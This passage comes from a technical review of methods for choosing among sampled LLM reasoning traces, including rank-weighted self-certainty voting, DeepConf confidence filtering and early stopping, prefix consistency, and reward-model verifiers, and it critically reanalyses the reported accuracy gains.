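Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by using ranks. Their method adapts the Borda count, an election system in which voters rank the options. It ranks the N candidates by self-certainty, from highest to lowest, and the answer from the candidate at rank r receives (N − r + 1)^p votes. When p = 0, each candidate counts for one vote, as in majority voting. As p grows, the top candidate outweighs the rest, and the method approaches best-of-N selection.

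In one of their examples, the problem is to find the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 but every second one costs 60% of that. The correct answer is $64. Six responses, ordered from most to least certain, give 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. The table shows the votes for each answer.

| p | 12.5 | 64 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 216 | 189 | 36 |

Plain voting returns 50, the most certain response gives 12.5, and only the intermediate setting returns the correct answer. With p = 0.3, one of the values Kang and colleagues recommend, the result would still be 50.

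The gains over plain voting are small. On MATH with 64 samples, the best setting raised accuracy from 63.40% to 64.10%, a gain of 35 problems out of 5,000. The researchers also ran one trial with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on MATH's Level 3 problems. With 64 samples, rank-weighted voting scored 88.06% and plain voting 87.62%, a difference of five problems out of 1,131. Self-certainty alone scored 84.08%.

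With only four samples per question, the same model solved 13 more problems. Votes among so few samples often tie, and ranking by confidence breaks the ties. A value of p close to zero would change the result of a plain vote only when there is a tie, so testing such a value would show how much of the gain comes from tie-breaking.

Self-certainty outperforms other scores in best-of-N selection, but most of that advantage disappears in this kind of vote. In one run on MATH's hardest level, plain voting scored 37.99%. The best result with self-certainty was 39.43%, and the best with Gini concentration was 39.35%, a difference of one problem. With p = 0.5, both Gini concentration and negative entropy did better than self-certainty. Even perplexity raised accuracy to 38.60%.

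### Choosing the exponent

On MATH, the best p rose from 0.5 with 8 samples to 1.2 with 64. A mild weighting has little effect in a large pool. With 64 candidates and p = 0.3, the top candidate gets only about 1.2 times as many votes as one in the middle, compared with 2.3 times for p = 1.2. Kang and colleagues' rule of thumb is 0.3 for up to 16 samples and 1.2 for 32 or more. Very high values can lower accuracy. The paper's figure of 60.02% for p = 2 with 64 samples on MATH would be an example, but it may be a misprint, because the axis of the paper's plot of these results starts at about 62.8%.

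Choosing p by its accuracy on the test questions exaggerates the gain, because some settings will do well by luck. In the main experiment, taking the best of the four reported values of p for each of the eight combinations of benchmark and pool size gives an average gain of 0.52 points over plain voting. Using p = 0.7 throughout gives 0.34 points, so about a third of the apparent gain comes from choosing p in hindsight. The rest is probably real for this model, since p = 0.7 beat plain voting in all eight cases, and fixed values of 0.3 and 1.2 gave almost the same average gain. But the eight cases are not independent, because the smaller pools are subsets of the larger ones.

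Kang and colleagues recommend tuning p on separate validation questions and report that a few hundred are typically enough. But a gain of 0.34 points is only one question out of 300. With a set that size, a developer could rule out a harmful setting but could hardly distinguish p = 0.5 from p = 0.7, and might as well use a fixed, moderate value.

In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) tested five values of p with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and their results show how noisy such tuning can be. With eight samples on GSM8K, plain voting scored 31.61%, and only one of the five values did better, at 32.22%. With two samples, p cannot affect the result, because any positive value selects the higher-ranked candidate's answer. Yet the reported two-sample accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark,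 ranged from 14.11% to 14.51%, probably because each setting used new samples.

Tests on other models mostly found small gains. Zhou and colleagues used p = 1.2 for all five of their models, and rank-weighted voting averaged 79.63%, compared with 78.71% for plain voting. Most of this gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, while the gains on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond were about 0.2 points each. In *VisConf*, a fixed p of 0.7 gained 0.15 points in one comparison and 0.46 in another. In *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026), increasing the pool from 3 to 16 samples improved accuracy by 3.5 points for rank-weighted voting, 2.8 for plain voting and 1.1 for picking the most confident sample.

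A broader test found no reliable benefit from confidence weights. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared seven confidence-weighted methods with plain voting on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Tests of single combinations can easily miss a gain of a third of a point, so this result rules out a large, general benefit but not a small one.

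### Code generation

Majority voting on final answers does not work when each response is a different program, but self-certainty can still rank the programs. Kang and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, to compare self-certainty with universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all its responses and picks the one most consistent with the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

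| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.12 | 52.12 |
| One random sample | 18.14 | 52.12 |
| Universal self-consistency, 8 samples | 18.99 | 54.48 |
| Self-certainty, 8 samples | 21.21 | 54.74 |
| Self-certainty, 64 samples | 21.90 | 55.43 |

With 64 samples, self-certainty beat a random sample by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. Eight samples gave about four fifths of each gain. Universal self-consistency did worse than greedy decoding for Llama, probably because the small model is poor at identifying which programs agree. For the larger Qwen model, universal self-consistency came within 0.3 points of self-certainty, but it needs an extra model run with all eight programs as input, whereas self-certainty uses only the probabilities already computed when the programs were generated.

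The experiment omits perplexity, the most relevant comparison. Mean log-probability also beat a random sample in the Codex experiments, so it is unclear how much the rest of the distribution adds for code. Developers who can run the programs safely can also use voting based on what the programs do, as Zhou, Tan and colleagues did. Voting beat self-certainty wherever Kang and colleagues could count answers, so it might do so here too.

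## Scores from the top few tokens

Self-certainty depends heavily on tokens that the model would almost never write, and it reduces a trace of perhaps 20,000 tokens to one number, which can hide a bad stretch. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DeepConf, which uses only the most likely tokens at each position and scores parts of a trace separately. DeepConf then leaves low-scoring traces out of a majority vote or stops them before they finish.

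### Token confidence

At each position, DeepConf takes the k most likely next tokens, with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, and computes

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log pⱼ

The released code uses k = 20. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses k = 5 to save memory.

High token confidence means that most of the k tokens are very improbable, which normally happens when one token has almost all the probability. If 20 tokens have a probability of 0.05 each, token confidence is 3.0. It rises to 5.0 if one token has 0.9 and the other 19 share the rest equally, and to 9.4 if that one token has 0.999.

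If k were the size of the vocabulary, token confidence would be self-certainty plus a constant. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of self-certainty that averages token confidence over a whole trace with k = 20. This formula ignores the probability outside the top 20 tokens, so if all 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, token confidence would be 11.8, which is oddly higher than in any of the examples above. Trained models rarely come near such a flat distribution, so this should matter little in practice.

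### Scoring parts of a trace

DeepConf smooths token confidence with a sliding window. At each position, it averages the last 2,048 values (1,024 in some versions), so neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. Fu and colleagues compare four scores for a trace:

- average trace confidence, the mean over all tokens
- lowest group confidence, the average of the weakest window
- bottom 10% group confidence, the mean of the lowest tenth of the windows
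- tail confidence, the average over the last 2,048 tokens

The argument for using the weakest window is that one failed step can ruin a solution even if the rest is fine. Suppose a trace of 20,000 tokens has a token confidence of 17 except for one stretch of 2,048 tokens at 13. Its average is 16.6. Another trace stays at 16.5 from start to finish. The first trace has the higher average, but its weakest window is 13, compared with 16.5 for the second.

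A window this long can only detect prolonged drops in confidence. A dip of 4 lasting 50 tokens lowers the window's average by just 0.1, and an error that the model makes confidently causes no dip.

The argument for tail confidence is that the last steps produce the answer, and that reasoning often gets worse toward the end of a long trace.

### Weighting and filtering

DeepConf can weight each trace's vote by any of these scores. As with per-token probabilities, the weights are so similar that this is nearly the same as plain voting.

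Filtering has a much larger effect than weighting. DeepConf keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of traces and takes a weighted vote among them. Suppose 40% of the traces give the right answer and 50% share a wrong one. If the correct traces have an average weight of 17 and the others 16, the wrong answer still wins without filtering. But if 15% of the correct traces and only 6% of those with the shared wrong answer are in the top 10%, the right answer has twice as many votes after filtering.

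The same mechanism can turn a correct vote into a wrong one when the most confident traces share an error, because the filter removes the correct traces that would have outvoted them.

### Results with 512 traces

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per problem with five open models, then drew a sample of 512 traces 64 times and averaged the results. The table gives some of these accuracies in per cent. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the GPT-OSS models are open-weight models from OpenAI. HMMT is a mathematics contest run by Harvard and MIT students. The last row gives the average over 23 combinations of model and benchmark.

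| Model and benchmark | Plain voting | Weighted by average | Top 10% by average | Top 10% by weakest window | Top 10% by tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
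| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Average of 23 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

Weighting by average confidence barely changed the vote anywhere. Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence raised accuracy in 16 of the 23 cases and lowered it in six.

Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 99.9%, which the paper's abstract highlights, beats plain voting by less than one problem. On HMMT, the same model loses slightly more than one problem relative to plain voting, while DeepSeek-8B gains about four. Averaging 64 runs removes most of the randomness from sampling traces, but it doesn't make up for the small number of problems.

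The average gain of 1.5 points from tail filtering also depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek-8B, which gained 5.5 points on average over its five benchmarks. The average gain across the other 18 results was less than 0.4 points.

The evidence that local scores beat the whole-trace average is weaker than the argument for them suggests. With the same 10% filter, the whole-trace average did nearly as well overall and had the best result in the table for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT. Filtering by the weakest window seems more useful for limiting losses. Its worst result was 4.7 points below plain voting, while filtering by the whole-trace average fell 12.6 points below with GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT. The start of a trace was the least informative part. Keeping the 10% of traces that scored highest on their first tenth gave an average accuracy of 81.9%, lower than plain voting.

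Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer, and recommend keeping 90% when stability matters most. Keeping 90% by tail confidence gained 0.3 points on average.

### Stopping weak traces early

The weakest window has a practical advantage, because its score can only fall as a trace grows. Once a window drops below the cutoff for filtering, the trace can't recover, and the program can stop generating it. For each question, the online version of DeepConf works as follows:

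1. Generate 16 complete traces and compute the weakest window of each.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of these traces would pass, or the top 90% in the cautious version.
3. Generate further traces, and stop any trace as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
4. Hold a weighted vote among the traces that pass, and finish when one answer has 95% of the weight or the number of traces reaches the limit.

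With only 16 traces, the 10% threshold depends on the best two or three. Accuracy still stayed within about 1.5 points of that achieved by filtering complete traces.

The table compares plain voting over 512 traces with both versions at the same limit.

| Model and benchmark | Voting accuracy | Top 10%: accuracy | Top 10%: tokens saved | Top 90%: accuracy | Top 90%: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
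| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 70.0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 78.1% | 52.7% | 82.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% | 97.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% | 93.0% | 32.0% |

Across all 23 combinations, the 10% version saved between 44% and 85% of the tokens, and the 90% version between 17% and 59%.

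Much of this saving comes from step 4, which needs no confidence scores. On AIME 2024, plain voting with DeepSeek-8B used 355 million tokens. Stopping weak traces cut this to 151 million, and also finishing at 95% agreement cut it to 78 million. For Qwen3-32B, stopping weak traces saved 60 million of 200 million tokens, and finishing at 95% agreement saved another 74 million.

A fairer baseline would be a plain vote that also stops early. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, which stops sampling once the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. With Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, it needed about a fifth as many tokens as ordinary voting to come close to the same final accuracy. The method saved less in some other settings, and on two of 12 combinations of model and benchmark it never came that close.

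### The weakest window and length

A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest window score tends to be lower by chance. Mallappa (2026) tested how much of DeepConf's score this effect explains in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*. The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with 16 traces for each of 200 MATH500 and 300 GSM8K problems. DeepConf used its usual settings, the top 20 tokens and a 2,048-token window.

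The table gives the AUROC for pairs of traces that answer the same question.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Weakest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking the traces by length alone did better on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length predicts, the rest was no better than chance.

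The effect also appears within single traces. When Mallappa extended the scored part of long MATH500 traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of the weakest window fell by 0.74. When the tokens' confidence values were shuffled, it fell by only 0.15. In the original order, confidence drifts slowly, so a window of 2,048 tokens can lie entirely within a low period. Shuffling spreads the low values evenly, so all windows have nearly the same confidence.

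Mallappa also examined words such as "Wait", which Fu and colleagues describe as signs of disrupted reasoning. Confidence dropped sharply at these words and recovered over about 50 tokens, but the drop looked the same in correct and incorrect traces. Incorrect traces had slightly more of these words, with 6.7 per thousand tokens on MATH500 compared with 5.8 in correct traces.

Filtering did not consistently improve accuracy, and stopping weak traces did no better than sampling fewer traces with the same compute. However, MATH500 left little room for improvement, since plain voting scored 92.0% and oracle accuracy was 92.5%. On GSM8K, the figures were 91.0% and 98.0%, so a better selector could have helped. Many traces were also shorter than 2,048 tokens, so their weakest-window score was just the average over the whole trace.

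These results may not carry over to larger models with much longer traces. But they show that DeepConf's main experiments lack an important control. The experiments don't test keeping the shortest 10% of traces, so some of the gain at 512 traces could come from choosing shorter traces.

### Smaller pools

Most developers can generate far fewer than 512 traces. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used 128 traces per question from the same 1.5B model and tested on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. For DeepConf, they used the top 20 tokens, the last 2,048 tokens for tail confidence and 1,024-token windows for the bottom 10% score. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The MMLU questions are multiple-choice and cover science and mathematics.

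| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 93.33 | 94.67 | 81.67 |
| Tail, keep 90% | 93.67 | 94.67 | 82.00 |
| Bottom 10% of windows, keep 90% | 93.67 | 94.67 | 81.33 |
| Tail, keep 10% | 92.33 | 93.67 | 74.67 |
| Bottom 10% of windows, keep 10% | 92.00 | 92.67 | 73.33 |
| NeuralConf | 94.07 | 94.93 | 82.40 |

Keeping 90% of the traces never changed the result by more than one question. Keeping 10% lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by seven or eight points on MMLU.

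Liu and colleagues attribute the seven-point loss to the small pool, since the filter leaves only about 13 traces. Pool size is probably not the whole explanation, because a vote among 13 random traces usually comes close to a vote among 128. The size of the loss suggests that the filter often kept the wrong traces. Comparing the filtered vote with a vote among 13 randomly chosen traces would settle the question.

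NeuralConf, the paper's own method, is a small neural network that uses the last 2,048 confidence values to predict whether an answer is correct. It answered at most about two more questions correctly than plain voting, and it had to be trained on questions with known answers.

Gains in other settings have also been small. Li and colleagues shortened the window to 64 tokens to suit the short traces of Qwen2.5-0.5B. With eight samples on GSM8K, DeepConf scored 33.36%, less than two points above plain voting at a temperature of 1. Plain voting at a temperature of 0.6 scored 41.32%, so lowering the temperature helped far more than using DeepConf. On web-browsing tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best version of DeepConf and 43.2% for voting.

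Filtering by ordinary likelihood may work about as well. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) filtered pools of 160 votes by mean log-probability and used separate questions to choose how many votes to keep. Three of the four pools gained 0.4 to 0.5 points over plain voting, and the fourth, whose errors were most alike, gained nothing.

### Changes in confidence along a trace

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, found that confidence tends to rise more from the beginning to the end of correct traces than of incorrect ones. Their method, Confidence Dynamic Gain (CDG), scores each trace by

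average confidence + β × (confidence in the last tenth − confidence in the first tenth)

It then multiplies the mean score of each answer's traces by the square root of the number of traces, which gives the number of votes less influence. Suppose one answer comes from 400 traces with an average confidence of 16 and no rise, and another comes from 100 traces with the same average and a rise of 2. With β = 10, the first answer scores 20 × 16 = 320 and the second scores 10 × (16 + 10 × 2) = 360, so the second wins with a quarter as many votes.

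Wang, Liu and colleagues sampled 512 traces per problem from four models on four mathematics contests. They ran DeepConf in two ways, weighting all votes by average confidence and keeping the top 10% by the last 2,048 tokens. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single sample | 59.4% |
| Plain voting | 69.2% |
| DeepConf, average, no filter | 69.8% |
| DeepConf, tail, top 10% | 72.9% |
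| CDG | 74.6% |

This supports DeepConf's tail filter with a partly different set of models. For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT, for example, the filter raised accuracy from 70.0% to 83.3%, almost exactly as Fu and colleagues had found. CDG gained a further eight problems out of 480, although it did no worse than plain voting on any of the 16 combinations.

The rise in confidence seems to help. When the researchers used only the confidence at the end of a trace, without subtracting the confidence at the beginning, accuracy fell to 70.2%. They also split the traces into a shorter and a longer half, and CDG kept its advantage in both, so length is unlikely to explain all of that advantage.

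CDG needs some questions with known answers to set β, which was 10 for two models and 3 for the others. The researchers set β on one contest and tested CDG on the other three, repeating this for each contest. They left out the Qwen3 models because their training controls entropy, which disrupts the pattern that CDG relies on. DeepConf's tail filter had its largest loss with Qwen3-8B, so the results without these models may overstate how well CDG works on models in general.

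### Repeating the end of a trace

Iwase and colleagues' own method, prefix consistency, needs no token probabilities. It cuts each trace after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the answer stays the same. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced correct answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22% of the time.

Each answer then receives votes according to how often it appeared. In the PC-cubic version, an answer that appears both times counts as one vote, and an answer that appears only once counts as an eighth of a vote. If a question had two possible answers, with reproduction rates of 66% for the right one and 22% for the wrong one, the right answer would need about 25% of the original samples to win in a large pool, compared with more than 50% under plain voting.

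Iwase and colleagues compared this signal with DeepConf on one science benchmark and three mathematics contests. They sampled 128 traces per problem, or 64 for Ministral3-14B. They computed DeepConf's scores from complete traces, without early stopping, using the top 20 tokens and 1,024-token windows. The table shows the within-question AUROC, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Prefix consistency | Tail | Bottom 10% of windows | Self-certainty |
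|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Tail confidence was the best of the three scores for every model, while the score based on the weakest windows was no better than chance for two models. For Ministral3-14B, all three scores ranked wrong traces above correct ones more often than not, so filtering its traces by confidence would tend to favor the wrong ones.

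Filtering did poorly even with models whose tail confidence was informative. With GPT-OSS-20B and five million tokens per problem, keeping the top 10% by tail confidence scored below plain voting on FrontierScience-Olympiad (47.2% vs. 53.7%) and on all three contests. With GPT-OSS-120B, the filter gained 0.9 points on AIME 2025 but lost 1.8 on HMMT 2026, where weighting votes by tail confidence without filtering gained 2 points.

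Prefix consistency saved more tokens, even after counting those in the repeated text. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, PC-cubic typically needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to come close to voting's final accuracy. The gains at a fixed number of tokens were smaller. With one million tokens per problem on FrontierScience-Olympiad, PC-cubic scored 50.8% with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 49.5% for plain voting. With Nemotron3-30B, it scored 48.6%, compared with 46.8% for plain voting.

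The method fails when wrong answers are as stable as correct ones. On the same science problems, Nemotron2-9B reproduced 45% of its correct answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones. PC-cubic scored 19.9%, compared with 20.3% for plain voting. The method also requires a reasoning trace that the developer can cut and continue, and many commercial models do not provide one.

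## Reward models compared with likelihood

Confidence scores reuse numbers that the model computed while it wrote the candidates. A reward model needs separate training and extra computation for every candidate, so it is worth using only if it identifies correct solutions better than confidence scores do. This is reasonable to expect because a reward model is trained on a different target.

Pretraining a language model raises the probability of whatever text came next in the data, whether or not it was true. Later training on problems with known answers makes successful traces more probable, so likelihood carries some information about correctness. But likelihood also depends on how common the wording is, so a model can assign a higher probability to a familiar mistake than to a correct solution in unusual notation.

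A verifier is a reward model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct, with a score v between 0 and 1. During training, its loss is −log v for a correct solution and −log(1 − v) for a wrong one. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when v equals the share of similar solutions that are correct, so unusual notation lowers the score only if solutions that use it are wrong more often.

An experiment in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) shows that a model can be good at solving problems while its likelihood is a poor guide to which of another model's solutions are correct. Chegini and Feizi sampled 32 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 MATH problems and ranked them by the mean log-probability that Qwen2.5-32B gave them. The larger model solves 78.0% of these problems itself, but the solutions it ranked highest were correct only 52.6% of the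 time. Majority voting reached 63.0%, and a single greedy response from the small model reached 52.8%. The oracle accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is correct, was 83.8%.

### Training a verifier

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early verifier of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label.

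*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual solution steps. With 1,860 solutions to choose from for each problem in a subset of MATH, a process reward model trained on these labels was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting.

Because human labels are expensive, later projects generated step labels automatically. One method cuts a solution off after a step, has a model finish it several times, and uses the share of right answers as the step's label. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the label is 0.75. These labels are noisy because a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a reward model that slightly outperformed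 Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used process reward model, without the large set of additional step labels used to train that model. The comparison averaged best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 over six generators and pools of 8 to 128 candidates.

Combining the step scores can bring back a length bias. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives the sum and the minimum as the typical choices. The sum favours long solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.8 add up to 8, while five steps that each score 0.9 add up to 4.5. The minimum tends to favour short solutions, because every extra step is another chance of a low score.

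Some reward models use token probabilities. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) score a step by the difference between its log-probabilities under two language models, only one of which was trained on outcome labels. Wording that is equally probable under both models adds nothing to the score, so the score mostly reflects the effect of the training on correctness.

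Other verifiers write out their checks before scoring a solution. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to comment on a solution and then say whether it is correct. The score is the probability of the word "Yes", which a developer can average over several comments. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a model analyse each step before judging it. Both methods use the probability of a token in the verdict, whereas likelihood uses the probabilities of the tokens in the solution itself. A written check can be as long as the solution, so this kind of verifier may take as much compute as sampling more candidates.

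Asking a model to judge answers is less effective if it hasn't been trained as a verifier. Leang and colleagues rated each candidate by the probability that the generator would call its own answer true. With six candidates on MATH500, this method scored 1.0 to 5.6 points lower than PiCSAR for four of five models.

A verifier can also lower its training loss by learning which questions are easy instead of checking solutions, but this does not help it rank candidates for the same question. Preference models avoid this problem because they learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. If the preferred response gets reward a and the other gets b, the usual loss is −log σ(a − b), where σ is the logistic function. Anything that depends only on the question cancels out of a − b, so the model has to learn differences between responses, although the preferred response is not always the more correct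 one.

### PiCSAR and two preference models

Leang and colleagues compared PiCSAR with two models that score highly on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a very large set of preferences. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times as large, grades responses against criteria written in plain language. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. PiCSAR's figures match its results with six candidates, so the rows for the sum and the oracle also use six candidates.

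| Selector | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 63.95 | 90.77 |
| PiCSAR | 64.47 | 90.94 |
| Skywork | 65.00 | 90.49 |
| LMUnit | 65.70 | 91.57 |
| Oracle | 75.00 | 95.67 |

The paper describes this as parity with Skywork, which is fair for the averages, but the individual results favour the reward models. Skywork beat PiCSAR in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and LMUnit beat it in seven. PiCSAR's higher average on GSM8K comes entirely from Llama-3.1-70B, for which Skywork scored only 89.83%. Plain voting scored 94.00% there, so either Skywork failed badly on this model's solutions or the figure is wrong. The gaps on MATH500 were all below two points, which is fewer than ten problems per model.

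The plain sum of log-probabilities also came within two points of LMUnit on both benchmarks. This is a good result for likelihood, but it is more informative about these two reward models than about reward models for mathematics. People and AI judges prefer responses for many reasons, including tone, layout and completeness, and a model that has learned these preferences may give a high reward to a well-presented but incorrect solution.

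Specialised training can make a large difference. When Kang and colleagues ranked candidates from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a process reward model for mathematics beat perplexity by more than seven points, far more than any average gap in the table. A fair test of PiCSAR would therefore include such a model and a pool of more than six candidates.

### Ranking finished solutions or guiding them

Chegini and Feizi tested likelihood, self-certainty, voting and the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in the same study. But they used the reward model to guide the small model during generation, not to rank finished solutions. At each step, the small model generated several continuations, and the program kept the one with the highest reward.

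They guided generation by likelihood in a similar way. The small model proposed chunks of 20 tokens, and the program kept the chunk with the highest mean log-probability under Qwen2.5-32B. In a contrastive version, the program subtracted the small model's mean log-probability from that of the large model. Equal chunk lengths matter because the large model gave longer reasoning steps higher average probabilities. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32 candidates or continuations. Minerva Math is a set of 272 quantitative problems.

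| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 79.7 | 63.0 | 26.1 |
| Self-certainty | 67.5 | 52.6 | 20.6 |
| Large model's likelihood, finished solutions | 80.7 | 52.6 | 21.3 |
| Large model's likelihood, guiding | 90.4 | 67.4 | 36.0 |
| Contrastive likelihood, guiding | 92.5 | 68.8 | 39.0 |
| Reward model, guiding | 92.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 |

On MATH, guiding the small model with the reward model scored 17 points higher than using likelihood to choose among finished solutions. Most of this gap comes from guiding, since likelihood also gained 15 points when it was used to guide the small model. When both were used for guiding, the reward model scored about two points higher than plain likelihood on GSM8K and MATH, but almost four points lower on Minerva Math.

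The reward model outperformed likelihood when the generator was stronger. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, Qwen2.5-72B as the likelihood scorer and 16 candidates, the reward model averaged 65.2% over five benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for contrastive likelihood, 60.1% for voting and 55.7% for likelihood on finished solutions. Chegini and Feizi suggest that likelihood provides less useful information when the generator and scorer are closer in ability.

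These results show that a large model's likelihood can be useful for short pieces of text that share a beginning, even though it does poorly on whole solutions. They don't measure how well the 72B reward model would rank finished solutions.

### Scoring the generator's hidden states

A reward model normally reads a solution as text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrajSelector*, instead score the generator's hidden states, which are the vectors that the network computes at each token before it calculates the next-token probabilities. This lets a small scorer reuse the large model's work. The method has four steps:

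1. Sample reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B and split each one into steps at the blank lines.
2. Take the hidden state at the last token of each step.
3. Feed the sequence of hidden states to a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters, which gives each step a probability of being right, wrong or neutral.
4. Average the probabilities of "right" over the steps, and return the trace with the highest average.

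The researchers trained the scorer on about 134,000 traces, half of them correct, and left the generator unchanged. They had no step labels, so they labeled each step with the outcome of its whole trace. This mislabels good steps in failed traces and bad steps in successful ones, and the neutral class is meant to absorb these errors. The loss for a step is −log(right + neutral) in a correct trace and −log(wrong + neutral) in an incorrect one. As written, a scorer that called every step neutral would have a loss of zero but could not rank anything. The trained scorer evidently avoided this outcome, but the reason is not clear from the formula.

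The table shows how many of 260 competition problems from six benchmarks each method solved with 32 candidates. Yu and colleagues tested seven existing reward models, all with about 7 billion parameters, and the table includes four of them.

| Selector | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 104 |
| Math-Shepherd | 105 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 110 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 119 |
| Majority voting | 124 |
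| EurusPRM | 127 |
| TrajSelector | 137 |
| Oracle | 168 |

Six of the seven existing reward models solved fewer problems than majority voting, although they had been trained for mathematics or reasoning. The exception, EurusPRM, scores steps by the difference in log-probability between two models. TrajSelector solved 13 more problems than voting, six of them from BeyondAIME, the largest of the six benchmarks.

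It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the hidden states. TrajSelector was trained on traces from Qwen3-8B, which also generated the test candidates, and the other reward models did not have this advantage. A useful control would be a 0.6-billion-parameter scorer that is trained on the same data but reads the traces as text. The ablations change the loss, the generator and the scorer's starting weights, but not the type of input.

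Unfinished traces may also have affected the results. The program stopped every trace at 10,000 tokens, and a single sample from Qwen3-8B solved only 16 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (53%). Leang and colleagues measured a single-sample accuracy of 75.4% for the same model and contest, so many of the traces here probably reached the token limit before finishing. A scorer would beat random choice just by recognising unfinished traces. Voting ignores traces without an answer, so TrajSelector's lead over voting is better evidence that it can identify correct solutions than its lead over the other reward models. The study has no likelihood baseline.

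Hidden states have helped less with factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a probe, a classifier that reads hidden states, to choose among 32 traces from Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, the probe was right 77.8% of the time, voting 77.1% and the oracle 87.9%. On NQ-open, a set of web search questions, voting was right 49.2% of the time and the probe 45.8%.

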